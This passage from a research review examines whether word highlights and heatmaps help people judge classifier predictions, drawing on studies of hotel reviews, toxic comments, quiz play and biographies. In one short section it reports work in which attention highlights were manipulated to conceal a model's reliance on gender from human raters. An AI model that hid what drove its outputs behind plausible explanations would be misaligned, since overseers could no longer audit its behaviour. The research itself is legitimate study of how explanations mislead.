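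By this standard, Lai and Tan's readers followed the machine too little. If they switched equally often whether the machine was right or wrong, their accuracy of 61.9% with the label alone means that they switched in about 30% of disagreements, and their 72.5% with the heatmap means about 60%. (These rates are only a way of expressing the label's influence, because readers saw it from the start and had no separate first answer to switch from.) Even the random heatmap probably made people more accurate, because it led them to agree more often with a machine that was more accurate than they were.

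The same push lowers accuracy when the person is the better judge. If a reader is right 70% of the time and the machine 60%, switching to the machine's answer would correct an error on 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of the reviews and introduce one on 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%. A display that made this reader switch every time would therefore lower accuracy by ten percentage points.

So the defence depends on knowing how good the machine is, and the readers with the heatmap had no accuracy figure. At most they could compare its label with the correct answer on the three practice reviews. A machine that was right only 60% of the time would label all three correctly about one time in five. The practice reviews also came from the machine's training data, on which a classifier usually does better than on new text.

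They could not have told from the heatmap whether the classifier was accurate, since a model with every sign reversed would produce the same shading and be right only 13% of the time. A less extreme failure is more likely in practice, for instance if someone used the classifier on hotels outside Chicago. The heatmap would still shade ten words in every review, and the shading might make the classifier's labels more persuasive.

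Designers also can't count on people to notice such a change through experience. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), people reviewed a classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and highlighted the five words that contributed most. The task was easy enough for participants to recognise most of the classifier's errors. The classifier was 80% accurate in each of three rounds, yet participants believed that it was improving. Even those who had no reason to think that it was learning from them believed this, and the researchers found the same result with new participants when they varied the order of the passages.

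In a companion experiment on finding objects in images, participants believed that a system with constant accuracy was getting worse. All the groups in the text experiments saw highlighted words, so the results don't show whether highlights caused the mistaken impression that the classifier was improving. The text classifier's accuracy also stayed constant, so the experiments don't show how long readers would take to notice a drop.

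## Whether highlights help people catch the machine's mistakes

A display can raise people's accuracy without helping them notice a single mistake by the machine. If it leads them to follow the machine more often, and the machine is usually right, their accuracy and their overreliance both go up. Let m again be the machine's accuracy, and a and o the shares of its right and wrong answers that a person follows. A display that changes a by Δa and o by Δo changes the person's accuracy by

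m·Δa − (1 − m)·Δo

Suppose the machine is right 87% of the time, and a new display raises the share of its correct answers that people follow (a) from 60% to 70% and the share of its wrong answers that they follow (o) from 50% to 90% (these changes are invented). People's accuracy rises by 0.87 × 10 − 0.13 × 40 = 3.5 points, even though they catch fewer of the machine's mistakes. Lai and Tan's heatmap raised accuracy on the hotel reviews, yet people who saw it still followed nearly three quarters of the machine's wrong answers.

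Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, propose a stricter test. An explanation is useful, they argue, only if it lets people overturn the machine's mistakes more often than they disregard its right answers. For a person to do better than the machine alone, the mistakes caught must outnumber the right answers rejected:

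(1 − m)(1 − o) > m(1 − a)

It is hard to test whether people catch a machine's mistakes if it makes few of them, so Carton and colleagues gave people a machine that was often wrong.

### Toxic comments and an unreliable model

Participants judged comments from the discussion pages where Wikipedia's editors talk to one another. Because what counts as toxic is a matter of opinion, they predicted whether a small minority, a minority, a majority or a large majority of readers would call each comment toxic, with the boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. Carton and colleagues established the right answers by having 54 paid workers rate each comment.

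The researchers' classifier was right on 86% of the comments in the full dataset. They picked 96 comments, deliberately including many it got wrong, and expected it to be right on half of the 96. Judged against newly collected ratings, it was right on only 37.5%. Participants didn't know this figure, but the instructions warned them that the classifier was not entirely reliable. Each of the six conditions had 80 participants, who earned five cents for each correct answer.

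The highlights were all the same shade of red. They marked text that the model classified as toxic, but not text that counted against toxicity. The full version marked every such phrase, the partial version marked only the phrase that most supported the prediction, and the keyword version marked single words to which a separate linear model gave large weights. Comments that the model classified as harmless usually had few or no highlights.

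| Display | Correct | Agreement with the model | Toxicity judged too low | Toxicity judged too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Full highlights, no label | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Label only | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Label and full highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |
| Label and partial highlights | 52.6% | 51.9% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.7 |
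| Label and keyword highlights | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.9 |

(The paper calls the two kinds of error false negatives and false positives. They add up to 100% with the correct answers, so they must be shares of all judgements.)

Showing the model's label raised people's agreement with the model by ten points. Accuracy fell slightly, but not significantly, because people followed the model both when it was right and when it was wrong. Adding highlights to the label did not detectably change agreement or accuracy, whichever version of the highlights people saw.

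A rough calculation from the averages also shows that the label made people worse at resisting the model's errors, and that adding the full highlights did not fix this. When the model is right, agreeing with it and being right are the same thing, so any gap between accuracy and agreement comes from the 62.5% of comments it got wrong. Without the label, people gave the right answer to these comments about 18 percentage points more often than they gave the model's wrong one. With the label, they gave the two about equally often, whether or not they also had the full highlights.

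The highlights did change which errors people made. Without a label, they made people significantly more likely to underestimate toxicity and significantly less likely to overestimate it. The same pattern appeared when the highlights accompanied the label, but it was too weak to rule out chance. Carton and colleagues suggest that people focused on the marked text and neglected the rest, much as people searching pictures can miss targets outside the marked regions.

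When participants saw highlights as well as the label, they tended to agree less with predictions that a comment was toxic and more with predictions that it wasn't. A red phrase gives readers something to dispute, but a comment with no marks may have been especially misleading because it looks as if there is nothing to check. On a real website, this could mean that fewer harmless posts are removed but more abuse is left up.

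Highlights also saved time. The label alone slowed people down by 1.7 seconds per comment, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion. Adding the full highlights removed this delay completely (p = 0.032). Carton and colleagues describe this as a lighter mental burden, but they measured only time, and people may have been faster because they examined the model's answer less. They say that if time doesn't matter, showing no explanation may be better, since people then have to resolve disagreements with the model more thoroughly.

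The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy, so it could easily have missed a gain of two points. It also couldn't distinguish the effects of the three kinds of highlight very well, because the model predicted that about half of the comments were not toxic, and all three versions highlighted little or nothing in those comments. Carton and colleagues say that graded highlights, or highlights on words that suggest a comment isn't toxic, might have worked better.

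### When the person and the machine are equally good

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier experiments in which explanations had made people more accurate. In almost all of them, including both hotel-review studies, the machine alone would have done better than the person with its help. When a machine is much better than a person, the person probably also misjudges most of the cases the machine gets wrong, so they have few chances to correct it.

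Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the machine were about equally good. Two of the tasks were to say whether reviews were mainly positive or negative, one using beer reviews and the other book reviews. In pilot studies, unaided people were right on 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews. For each of these tasks, the researchers then selected 50 clear-cut reviews, of which the machine got 42 (84%) right. The third task used 20 questions from an American law school admission test, on which people scored 67% and the machine 65%.

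Each condition had about 100 participants, who earned a small amount for each correct answer and found out after each answer whether they were right. On the reviews, they could also earn a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which nobody could do by copying the machine.

Bansal and colleagues showed everyone who had the machine's help its predicted label and its confidence, a percentage they had adjusted to match how often the machine was right. They used this as the baseline because a confidence figure is easy to produce, and an explanation should add something to it. For the reviews, LIME chose the words to highlight. One display marked only words that supported the predicted label, in that label's colour. Another also marked words that supported the opposite label, in a second colour. For the admission test, the explanations were short written arguments, because highlighting words in a question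 can't show that two statements contradict each other.

People and the machine together were more accurate than either alone on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, unaided people in the main experiment scored 82%, and people shown the machine's label and confidence scored 89%. Adding highlights for the predicted label did not improve on this (88%, p = 0.24), and no kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any task.

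On the beer reviews and the admission test, explaining only the predicted answer made people more accurate when the machine was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These opposite effects are not visible in the overall figures. Because the machine was right on 84% of the reviews, following one percentage point more of its right answers offsets following about five points more of its wrong ones. Overall accuracy can therefore stay nearly the same while overreliance grows considerably.

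In one of the displays, a book review opens with praise and ends with criticism, and the machine wrongly labels it positive. If the display highlights only the praise, a reader may stop there and miss the criticism.

The book reviews were an exception. When the machine was wrong about them, people did about 5% better with highlights for the predicted label than with the confidence figure alone. Bansal and colleagues point out that most of the machine's mistakes on these reviews were ones that unaided people rarely made. Participants may have noticed some obvious errors and learned to rely on the machine less. In the exit survey, they reported ignoring it more than people on the other tasks did. However, this explanation came after the results, and the book reviews may have differed in other ways.

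### Changing the highlights with the machine's confidence

In a small trial on beer reviews, two-coloured highlights seemed to help more when the machine was wrong, and one-coloured highlights when it was right. Bansal and colleagues then tried to combine these advantages in a display that adapted to the machine's confidence. If confidence was above the median for the 50 reviews (about 89%), the display marked only words that supported the predicted label. Otherwise it marked words for both labels, to prompt the reader to think again.

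This made people follow the machine less when its confidence was low, as intended, but they were no more accurate overall than people who saw the confidence figure without highlights. Replacing LIME's words with phrases that one of the researchers had selected by hand made no significant difference either, so poorly chosen words can't be the whole reason the highlights failed to help.

The mix of reviews made it hard for the display to succeed. Of the 25 reviews with low confidence, the machine was right on 18 and wrong on 7. If the second colour only makes readers doubt all 25 equally, 18 of every 25 extra rejections will be mistakes. The second colour helps only if readers can tell which of these reviews the machine got wrong. The machine made just one mistake on the other 25 reviews. It was confident in that answer, and the display gave no counterargument.

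People could also tell roughly where to be careful from the confidence figure alone, because seven of the machine's eight mistakes were in the low-confidence half. Lai and Tan's readers had no such figure for individual reviews. An explanation might therefore help more where confidence scores are missing or badly calibrated, but supplying a good score would be a simpler remedy.

As in other experiments, people's opinions of the machine's help were a poor guide to whether it made them more accurate. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the adaptive display with hand-picked phrases called the help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the label and confidence. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

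### Quiz players under time pressure

The results were more favourable to highlights in an experiment on Quizbowl, a trivia game popular with American students. A question appears word by word, starting with obscure clues and ending with easy ones, and players can interrupt at any point to answer. A right answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses five, so good players need to know when they have enough evidence to answer.

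Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, gave Quizbowl players a computer teammate that searched Wikipedia and old quiz questions for the best match to the clues so far. It could show its ten best guesses with scores, passages from the documents that supported its top guess, or highlights on the words in the question that had produced the match. They switched each of these on or off at random for each question, giving eight combinations. They recruited 40 Quizbowl enthusiasts, who played against one another, and 40 Mechanical Turk workers, who played alone. After dropping players who had answered very few questions, they analysed 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices.

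Feng and Boyd-Graber used a statistical model (a regression) to separate the effect of the displays from the player's skill and the question's difficulty. Highlights were the most useful single aid for experts, and helped them even more when combined with the supporting passages. For novices, the passages were the most useful. Highlights also did more than the other aids to help both groups answer earlier.

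The experts' result is more interesting because the highlights could appear without the computer's guesses or passages. A quiz expert who sees "poll tax" and "Mexican-American war" highlighted can think of Thoreau without seeing the computer's answer. Readers of hotel reviews gained little from unsigned highlights, apparently because they didn't know what the highlighted words implied. The experts did know, and because they were under time pressure, they also had more to gain from having the important words picked out.

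Novices used the help less well. They answered much later than the experts without help and at about the same point with it, but they were still less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that the novices trusted the computer too much and couldn't tell its good suggestions from its bad ones, whereas the experts could ignore the bad ones.

The scoring rule gives some support to this interpretation. Answering gains points on average when the chance of being right is above one in three, so guessing early can make sense in a race. But the novices had no opponents and would have lost no points by waiting for easier clues, though they might still have hurried to finish sooner. The two groups differed in payment and competition as well as knowledge, so expertise may not explain the whole difference between them.

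*Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* (2025) found that how much people benefited from different kinds of explanation in a geography-guessing game depended on their experience and on their openness, a personality trait.

The quiz experiment shows that highlights can help knowledgeable people play faster and better, but not whether any of them did better than the computer would have done alone. Bansal and colleagues note that Feng and Boyd-Graber don't report the computer's accuracy on these questions, and that similar systems had beaten top players.

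### Explanations that a reader can check

In the quiz, a player could sometimes use the explanation to check the answer. One question described an essay by someone who had refused to pay a tax in protest against a war. The supporting passage said that Thoreau had done this, and three experts who saw it answered correctly before the question was half over. No expert without the passage did so before 72% of the question had appeared. But on a question about Copernicus, a confusing "not" in the passage led three experts to reject the computer's correct guess.

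Highlights on beer or hotel reviews don't allow this kind of check, because a marked word gives no reason for the label. Fok and Weld (2024) argue that an explanation improves people's decisions only if it lets them verify the machine's answer.

Experiments with other kinds of explanation show why the ability to check matters. *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) asked 454 people to moderate 30 online posts, sometimes with a sentence describing the prejudice the post implied. The researchers expected these sentences to help more than highlighting because subtle prejudice is rarely stated in the words themselves. Sentences written by experts raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on posts whose toxicity was easy to miss. Sentences written by the language model GPT-3.5 raised it by only 2.4 points on those posts and did not help overall.

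The language model's explanations were right for only 60% of these subtle posts, and wrong ones could mislead people. One explanation described a joke about people from Alabama marrying their relatives as a harmless joke about two websites. Of the people who saw it, 39.8% judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation. A prose explanation can give the reason that a highlight leaves out, but it can also make a wrong answer convincing. The experts' explanations were always right, so their benefit doesn't show that people can catch errors.

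Highlighted pictures provide weaker evidence of the same problem. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, showed 163 people pictures that a classifier had mislabelled, each beside a similar picture from its training data. On some pairs, boxes marked the matching parts. In one of the two sets of pictures, people rated the more ambiguous mistakes as slightly more correct when there were boxes, with an average of 3.04 instead of 2.83 on a five-point scale. The other set showed no such effect, and the researchers picked out the ambiguous pictures only after seeing the ratings. They also consider some of the leniency reasonable, as with a picture of a pie decorated with lemons that the classifier had labelled a lemon.

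### The most an explanation could add

When highlights fail to help, people may have ignored useful information, or the highlights may not have contained any. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes distinguishing these cases by comparing people with an imaginary ideal reader, who knows exactly how every feature of a text relates to the right answer and always makes the best possible decision.

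Let R₀ be the ideal reader's expected score without seeing the text, and R_X the expected score after reading it. The most that any explanation could add is then

R_X − R₀

For the hotel reviews, R₀ is 50%, because half are fake and even an ideal reader could only guess. If 95% of the reviews were genuine, always answering "genuine" would score 95%, and no explanation could add more than five points. This maximum depends on the task alone, so a researcher can estimate it before choosing an explanation.

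Guo and colleagues then prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reader, one who has the text and the predicted label and makes full use of both. A program computes the highlights from the text and the label, so this reader learns nothing new from them. The label itself also adds nothing if the reader has everything the machine used. Highlights can therefore help only because real people don't extract all the information in front of them. For example, they may not know that "my" is a sign of a fake, or they may know it but overlook the word.

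How much an explanation could help real people depends on how much they already get from the text. To measure this, Guo and colleagues take people's decisions without the explanation and calculate R_H, the best score the ideal reader could achieve from those decisions alone. The remaining gap is R_X − R_H. They also estimate how much of this gap the explanation could fill by itself, by giving the ideal reader both the people's decisions and the explanation. The explanation's actual effect is the difference between people's scores with and without it.

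They applied this to the data from Lai and Tan and from Bansal and colleagues. On the hotel reviews, people who saw only the predicted label captured about a fifth of the information an ideal reader could have got from the text. The heatmap and the similar reviews each contained about 40% to 50% of that information on their own. To get that much from them, a reader would have to know what every marked word implies, which Lai and Tan's readers did not.

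The real heatmap raised accuracy by 10 percentage points over the label alone (95% interval 7 to 13), and the random heatmap raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Combined with the agreement rate, these gains imply that people followed about two thirds of the machine's wrong answers with the random heatmap, slightly fewer than with the real one. That difference could be due to chance, but nothing here suggests that the real heatmap helped people catch mistakes.

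The results for beer and book reviews were almost the opposite. With one partial exception, the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already captured. Their measured effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 points. For two-coloured highlights on beer reviews, the interval ran from −3 to −1, so these may have made people slightly less accurate than the confidence figure alone. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the lack of benefit. They recommend testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what those people miss.

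The maximum is only as accurate as the estimate of the ideal reader's score. No dataset contains enough texts to show how every possible review relates to the truth, so Guo and colleagues group similar texts and check the result on texts they had set aside. By their figures, the maximum for hotel reviews is roughly 50 points, which would mean an ideal score close to 100%. The trained classifiers reached 86% to 91%, so this maximum may be too high. The measure also concerns overall accuracy, so a display could do well on it by getting people to copy a good machine. Detecting this would still require separate rates for the machine's right and wrong answers.

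Guo and colleagues also disagree with Fok and Weld. They argue that an explanation could improve decisions even if it doesn't let people verify an answer, as long as it prompts them to use what they know. For instance, a sign that the machine is unreliable contains no information about the review, but it may be a good reason to read the review more carefully. The adaptive display was an attempt to do this. It changed how often people agreed with the machine, but it didn't give them a better way to decide which answers to reject.

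### The average over many experiments

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of many experiments on people working with AI systems. About half of the experiments included explanations, according to Guo and colleagues. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* reports that neither explanations nor confidence scores had a significant effect on average across more than 300 measured effects. People who were less accurate than the machine also tended to be bad at deciding when to trust it.

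This finding agrees with the results on toxic comments and on reviews of beers and books, but it covers explanations of every kind, not just highlights. An average near zero can also include real gains and losses, such as the heatmap's gain on the hotel reviews.

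## How readers misread highlighted words, and how the choice of words steers them

Most of the experiments so far measured what people decided, on the assumption that they read the heatmap as its designer intended. But a reader may think a word more or less important than its shade indicates, or may judge the shade correctly and still draw a conclusion that the model doesn't support. Clearer graphics could prevent the first error, but they wouldn't help someone who correctly sees that "problems" weighs heavily in a product review and concludes that the customer was unhappy.

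### Misjudged shades

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed each of 50 paid workers 150 short sentences from online reviews. The words had shades of red that supposedly showed how much each one influenced a program for telling positive reviews from negative ones. The workers rated how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the program, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very).

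Schuff and colleagues had actually drawn the shades at random for each participant, without using a program to judge the words, so long and short words were equally dark on average. If people rated long words as more important, the difference had to come from the readers. They then fitted a statistical model to the ratings to separate the effect of the shade from the effects of the word and the sentence, and to allow for people who rate everything highly.

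Shade had by far the largest effect on how important people rated each word, so they could broadly read the heatmap. But five other things also shifted their ratings. Longer words got higher ratings, up to about eight letters, after which ratings fell. Words in long sentences got lower ratings. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones. A word got a lower rating when other words in its sentence were darker, even if its own shade was the same. Ratings also rose gradually over the course of the 150 sentences.

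Schuff and colleagues suggest that long words seem important because they have a larger patch of colour behind them. Participants' comments help explain some of the other effects. One participant counted four levels of colour in a sentence and gave a 3 to a word with the third darkest, comparing shades within the sentence rather than judging the shade itself. Another gave a 3 to a red full stop, unsure why a full stop would matter. Schuff and colleagues think that people like this replaced the hard question of what mattered to the program with the easier one of what would matter to them.

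They repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking program, and again in English with real scores from integrated gradients. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) then used sentences from Wikipedia. The table shows which properties had a statistically significant effect on ratings, beyond the effect of the shade.

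| Property | English reviews, random shades | German sentences, random shades | English reviews, real scores | English Wikipedia, random shades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Place in the series of sentences | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rank of the shade within the sentence | yes | no | yes | no |
| Positive or negative meaning | yes | not tested | no | not tested |
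| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no | no |
| How common the word is | no | no | yes | no |

Only word length had an effect in every experiment. Some effects that appeared in just one experiment may be specific to a language or task, or due to chance, since each experiment tested seven or more properties.

The size of these distortions is hard to put in everyday terms because the statistical model's estimates are on an abstract scale, not in points from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, the F statistic, which indicates how strongly the data support an effect, was 729 for shade and below 5 for everything else. People are therefore unlikely to mistake a very pale word for a very dark one, but they may well misjudge words of similar shade.

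This could matter for the hotel reviews, where "I" and "my" are among the signs of a fake. If the same distortion occurs there, these words will look less important than "Chicago" even when all three are the same shade of blue. But nobody in these experiments had to make a decision with the heatmap, so the results don't show that such distortions lead to wrong answers.

### The influence of neighbouring words

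The Wikipedia experiment mainly tested whether the shade of one word affects how people see the next word. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of "New York", where a program scores "New" and "York" separately but readers see a single name. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random shades and 36 who saw SHAP scores.

When the shading was random, a darker word on the left made a moderately shaded word seem more important if the two formed a phrase. If the two were unrelated, the darker word made the other seem less important by comparison. When the shading showed SHAP scores, the clearest effects within phrases came from the word on the right, which sometimes made its neighbour seem more important and sometimes less. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because SHAP scores within a sentence depend on one another.

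These effects are small, and two of the three significant effects with random shades only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.038 and 0.049). Jacovi and colleagues present the study as proof that neighbouring words can distort perception in a realistic setting, but don't assume the same pattern will hold elsewhere.

Whether the reader is making a mistake also depends on the model. A bag-of-words model doesn't represent phrases, so a reader who merges "New" and "York" imagines a connection that isn't there. A model that takes context into account may use the words together, and then showing a separate score for each may mislead more than merging them would. Jacovi and colleagues therefore question whether designers should keep showing importance word by word.

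### Corrected colours and bar charts

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in the experiment with real scores, in which 60 people each saw 50 sentences in each of three displays. One display was the ordinary heatmap. For another, they used their statistical model to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, and made those words paler or darker to compensate. The third showed each word's importance as a bar, separate from the text and drawn against a fixed maximum.

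The bars removed the effect of word length, as one would expect if the area of colour causes it. The corrected colours replaced that effect with a different, equally strong one. They did remove the upward drift in ratings over time, but this is weak evidence for the correction because the drift wasn't statistically significant with the ordinary heatmap in this experiment either. Most of the other distortions remained. Schuff and colleagues had expected bars to stop people from comparing words within a sentence, since every bar has the same fixed scale, but they found no improvement.

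Another drawback of bars is that people may dislike them. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, had five medical experts sort research articles by type, such as systematic reviews and randomised trials. Each expert sorted 200 articles with help from a neural network, which showed its predicted label and sometimes its attention scores for the words in the abstract. The scores appeared as a shaded background, darker or lighter text, or a bar under each word.

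After each article, the experts rated how helpful the highlighted words were, from 1 to 5. Bars averaged between 1.57 and 1.75 for the four types of article with reported comparisons. Where shaded backgrounds did significantly better, they averaged between 2.09 and 2.58. This contradicts a common principle of information design, that the display people can read most precisely serves them best. The experts also reported less mental effort with shaded backgrounds than with bars or no highlights, but they were least frustrated with no highlights.

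The experts' ratings measure preference, and Carvallo and colleagues don't report whether the experts sorted articles more accurately with one display than another. Five people are also too few to represent the profession. The experts may have given every kind of highlight low ratings because they had little use for the words, however they were displayed. The network was very accurate, and the experts rated its stated probability above 4 on average.

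### Words that seem to point the wrong way

Someone who reads every shade correctly can still misunderstand the model. In *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained linear classifiers on Amazon reviews and looked for words whose weights contradict common sense. "Problems" counted towards a positive prediction, and "fit" counted towards a negative one in reviews of car products.

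Both weights make sense given how customers write. Satisfied customers often say that they installed something "without any problems". Customers expect parts to fit, so they mention fit mainly when a part doesn't. Qu and colleagues tested people only on words whose removal made the classifier significantly worse, so such weights are not flukes of the training data.

A reader who doesn't know why a word is highlighted may reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. If "problems" is green, marking it as evidence of a positive review, in a review that praises a product for causing none, the reader may decide that the program is broken and ignore its correct answer. But a linear model gives "problems" the same weight in a review that complains of "nothing but problems", where the reader would be right to object. To tell these cases apart, the reader has to know which phrases gave the word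 its weight.

Qu and colleagues first tried to find puzzling words automatically. They used the language model BART to estimate how likely each word was to convey a positive opinion, and asked people to make the same estimate for 600 words. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.91. A designer could therefore compare a classifier's weights with a language model's estimates to find most of the words that need explaining before any reader sees them.

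Qu and colleagues then tested three ways of explaining these words on 300 people, in six groups of 50. Each person judged whether four puzzling words pointed to positive or negative reviews, and gave examples of how a customer might use them. One group had no help. The others had one of the following aids, or the chart together with one of the other two:

- a pie chart of how many training reviews containing the word were positive and how many negative
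- a sample of 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word
- a short list of common phrases containing the word, such as "no more problems", for each kind of review.

People with no help were right half the time, no better than guessing. The pie chart made people's judgements more accurate, but they didn't find it more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than having no aid, and they struggled to think of valid examples. People who had only the reviews or only the phrases gave valid examples more often. Combining the chart with the reviews or the phrases worked best overall, but only the combination with the phrases also significantly improved people's examples.

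The gain from the pie chart is less impressive than it looks because the chart almost reveals the answer. The results with the examples are better evidence that participants understood the word. But participants judged single words, not whole reviews, so the experiment doesn't show that understanding a puzzling word helps people catch a classifier's mistakes.

It partly solves the problem Lai and colleagues left open of how to supply the reason for a highlighted word without writing it by hand. Phrases are enough to explain "problems", because the neighbouring words give the reason. They would probably explain "Chicago" less well, because a reader could look at many phrases containing the word without realising that people who invent a hotel stay tend to leave out particular places in the city.

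### Same answers, different words

People may reject a sound answer because the highlighted words seem puzzling, or accept a bad one because the words look sensible. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested this by changing which words were highlighted while keeping the machine's answers the same.

In one study, 600 people read 14 short biographies and decided whether each one described a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the machine's predicted label, but a third saw no highlights. The others saw words that favoured "professor" highlighted in blue and words that favoured "teacher" in orange, with stronger colours for larger effects.

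The highlights came from two linear models with separate vocabularies. One used words related to the job, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other used words that predict a person's gender, including "she" and "husband" but also less obvious ones such as "dance" and "engineering". Schoeffer and colleagues chose biographies on which the two models gave the same label with similar probabilities, so the groups differed only in the highlights.

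The machine was right about eight of the 14 people. It mistook three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors, so all six mistakes followed gender stereotypes.

People who saw job-related words highlighted rated the fairness of the machine's procedures at 3.53 out of 5 on average, and people who saw gendered words highlighted rated it at 2.54. The lower rating is understandable, since guessing someone's occupation from the word "husband" seems a worse procedure. But the two models made the same six mistakes about the same six people, so anyone who took the job-related highlights as a sign that the machine treated men and women alike was wrong.

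The highlights also affected how often people overrode the machine by giving a different answer from its label. According to Gallaga's summary in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override it with gendered highlights than with job-related ones. Those who thought the machine least fair overrode 52% of its answers, compared with 31% for those who thought it most fair. This second comparison is only a correlation, and people who disagreed with the machine for other reasons may have rated it less fair afterwards.

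The additional overrides did not improve accuracy, which was 59.5% without highlights, 56.9% with job-related highlights and 58.0% with gendered ones. These differences were not significant (p = 0.260). With gendered highlights, people corrected more of the machine's mistakes but also rejected more of its right answers. Neither kind of highlight improved the ratio of corrected mistakes to rejected right answers.

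In the biographies chosen for the test, the machine labelled six women as teachers and six men as professors, and it was right about three in each group. Someone who rejected all twelve answers on suspicion of bias would fix six mistakes and make six new ones, ending up as accurate as someone who accepted them all. Accuracy could rise only if people could tell which of the stereotyped answers were wrong, and the highlights didn't help them do that. If the machine had been right more often, the same suspicion would have lowered their accuracy.

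### Fairer results without better judgement

People with gendered highlights were no more accurate, but their mistakes fell more evenly on men and women. Without highlights, people mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of the men professors. Gendered highlights narrowed this gap from about 19 percentage points to 9.7, and also narrowed the gap for the opposite mistake, taking teachers for professors. Job-related highlights widened both gaps, because people became less willing to question the machine's prediction that a man was a professor.

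If fairness means that men and women should face the same risk of a mistake, the gendered highlights helped. But they did so by shifting mistakes from some people to others. Female professors were more likely to be labelled correctly, while male professors were somewhat more likely to be labelled incorrectly.

The benefit also depended on the direction of the machine's bias. People evened out the mistakes because they pushed against stereotypes, and the machine's mistakes all followed stereotypes. If a machine had the opposite bias, the same behaviour would make the mistakes more uneven. Schoeffer and colleagues point out more generally that a model can be unfair without using gendered words, and that using them can sometimes make a model fairer. Highlights on such words are therefore an unreliable guide to whether a model's answers are fair.

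A newer experiment on parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), used explanations about fairness instead of highlighted words. People's decisions improved slightly, and there was some evidence that people shifted towards whatever idea of fairness the explanation expressed. The explanations did not significantly reduce people's tendency to follow the machine too readily. In both experiments, the designer's choice of what to explain seems to have influenced decisions without making people much better at spotting errors.

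### Words that the display leaves out

In the experiment on biographies, the highlights accurately reflected the models behind them. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that highlights can also leave out words a model relies on. They used neural networks that decided from a biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The networks relied partly on gender, and were less accurate when the researchers removed words such as "she" and "Ms."

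Three graduate students looked at the networks' answers with words highlighted according to attention scores. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the answers when the highlights were ordinary, but none of them when the highlights barely marked the gendered words, although the network still relied on gender. They rated these highlights nearly as believable as the ordinary ones, at 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00.

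Pruthi and colleagues used only three raters and set out to deceive them. But the result shows that people can't be expected to notice an omission when the remaining words look sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers treat highlights as evidence somebody chose. This may explain why people miss omissions, since plausible evidence gives them no reason to look for more.

A linear model makes this omission harder, because anyone with access to the weights can check the whole list, though a reader who sees only the ten largest weights can't. A model may also have no weight for "she" but large weights for words such as "dance", which could carry much of the same information. An accurate display would then show the words the model used, but most readers would still not recognise them as clues to gender.

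### What the designer can choose

A designer has to decide how many words to mark, whether to show which answer each word supports, how to draw the marks, and which model to explain. Researchers have tested all of these choices to some extent but have often measured different things.

Marking more or less of the text made no detectable difference to accuracy in Carton and colleagues' experiment on toxic comments, which comes closest to testing whether the number of marked words matters. The number could still change how important each word looks, because people compare shades within a sentence.

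The evidence about sign is stronger, since red and green highlights helped readers of hotel reviews more than blue ones did. Bars give a more accurate impression of importance than shading in one respect, but the medical experts liked bars least. Neither finding shows whether bars or shading would lead to better decisions.

The choice of model may be the easiest choice to overlook. Lai and colleagues found that people did better with highlights from a simple classifier than with those from a more accurate neural network. Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment showed that two models with the same answers can leave people with very different impressions. A designer with several equally accurate models could pick the one that highlights the most respectable-looking words, and people would probably object less often even though the answers were the same.

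Schoeffer and colleagues suggest telling people directly how often the machine is wrong about men and about women, but they didn't test this. It would give people the information they were trying to get from the highlights, though they still wouldn't know which of the machine's individual answers to reject.
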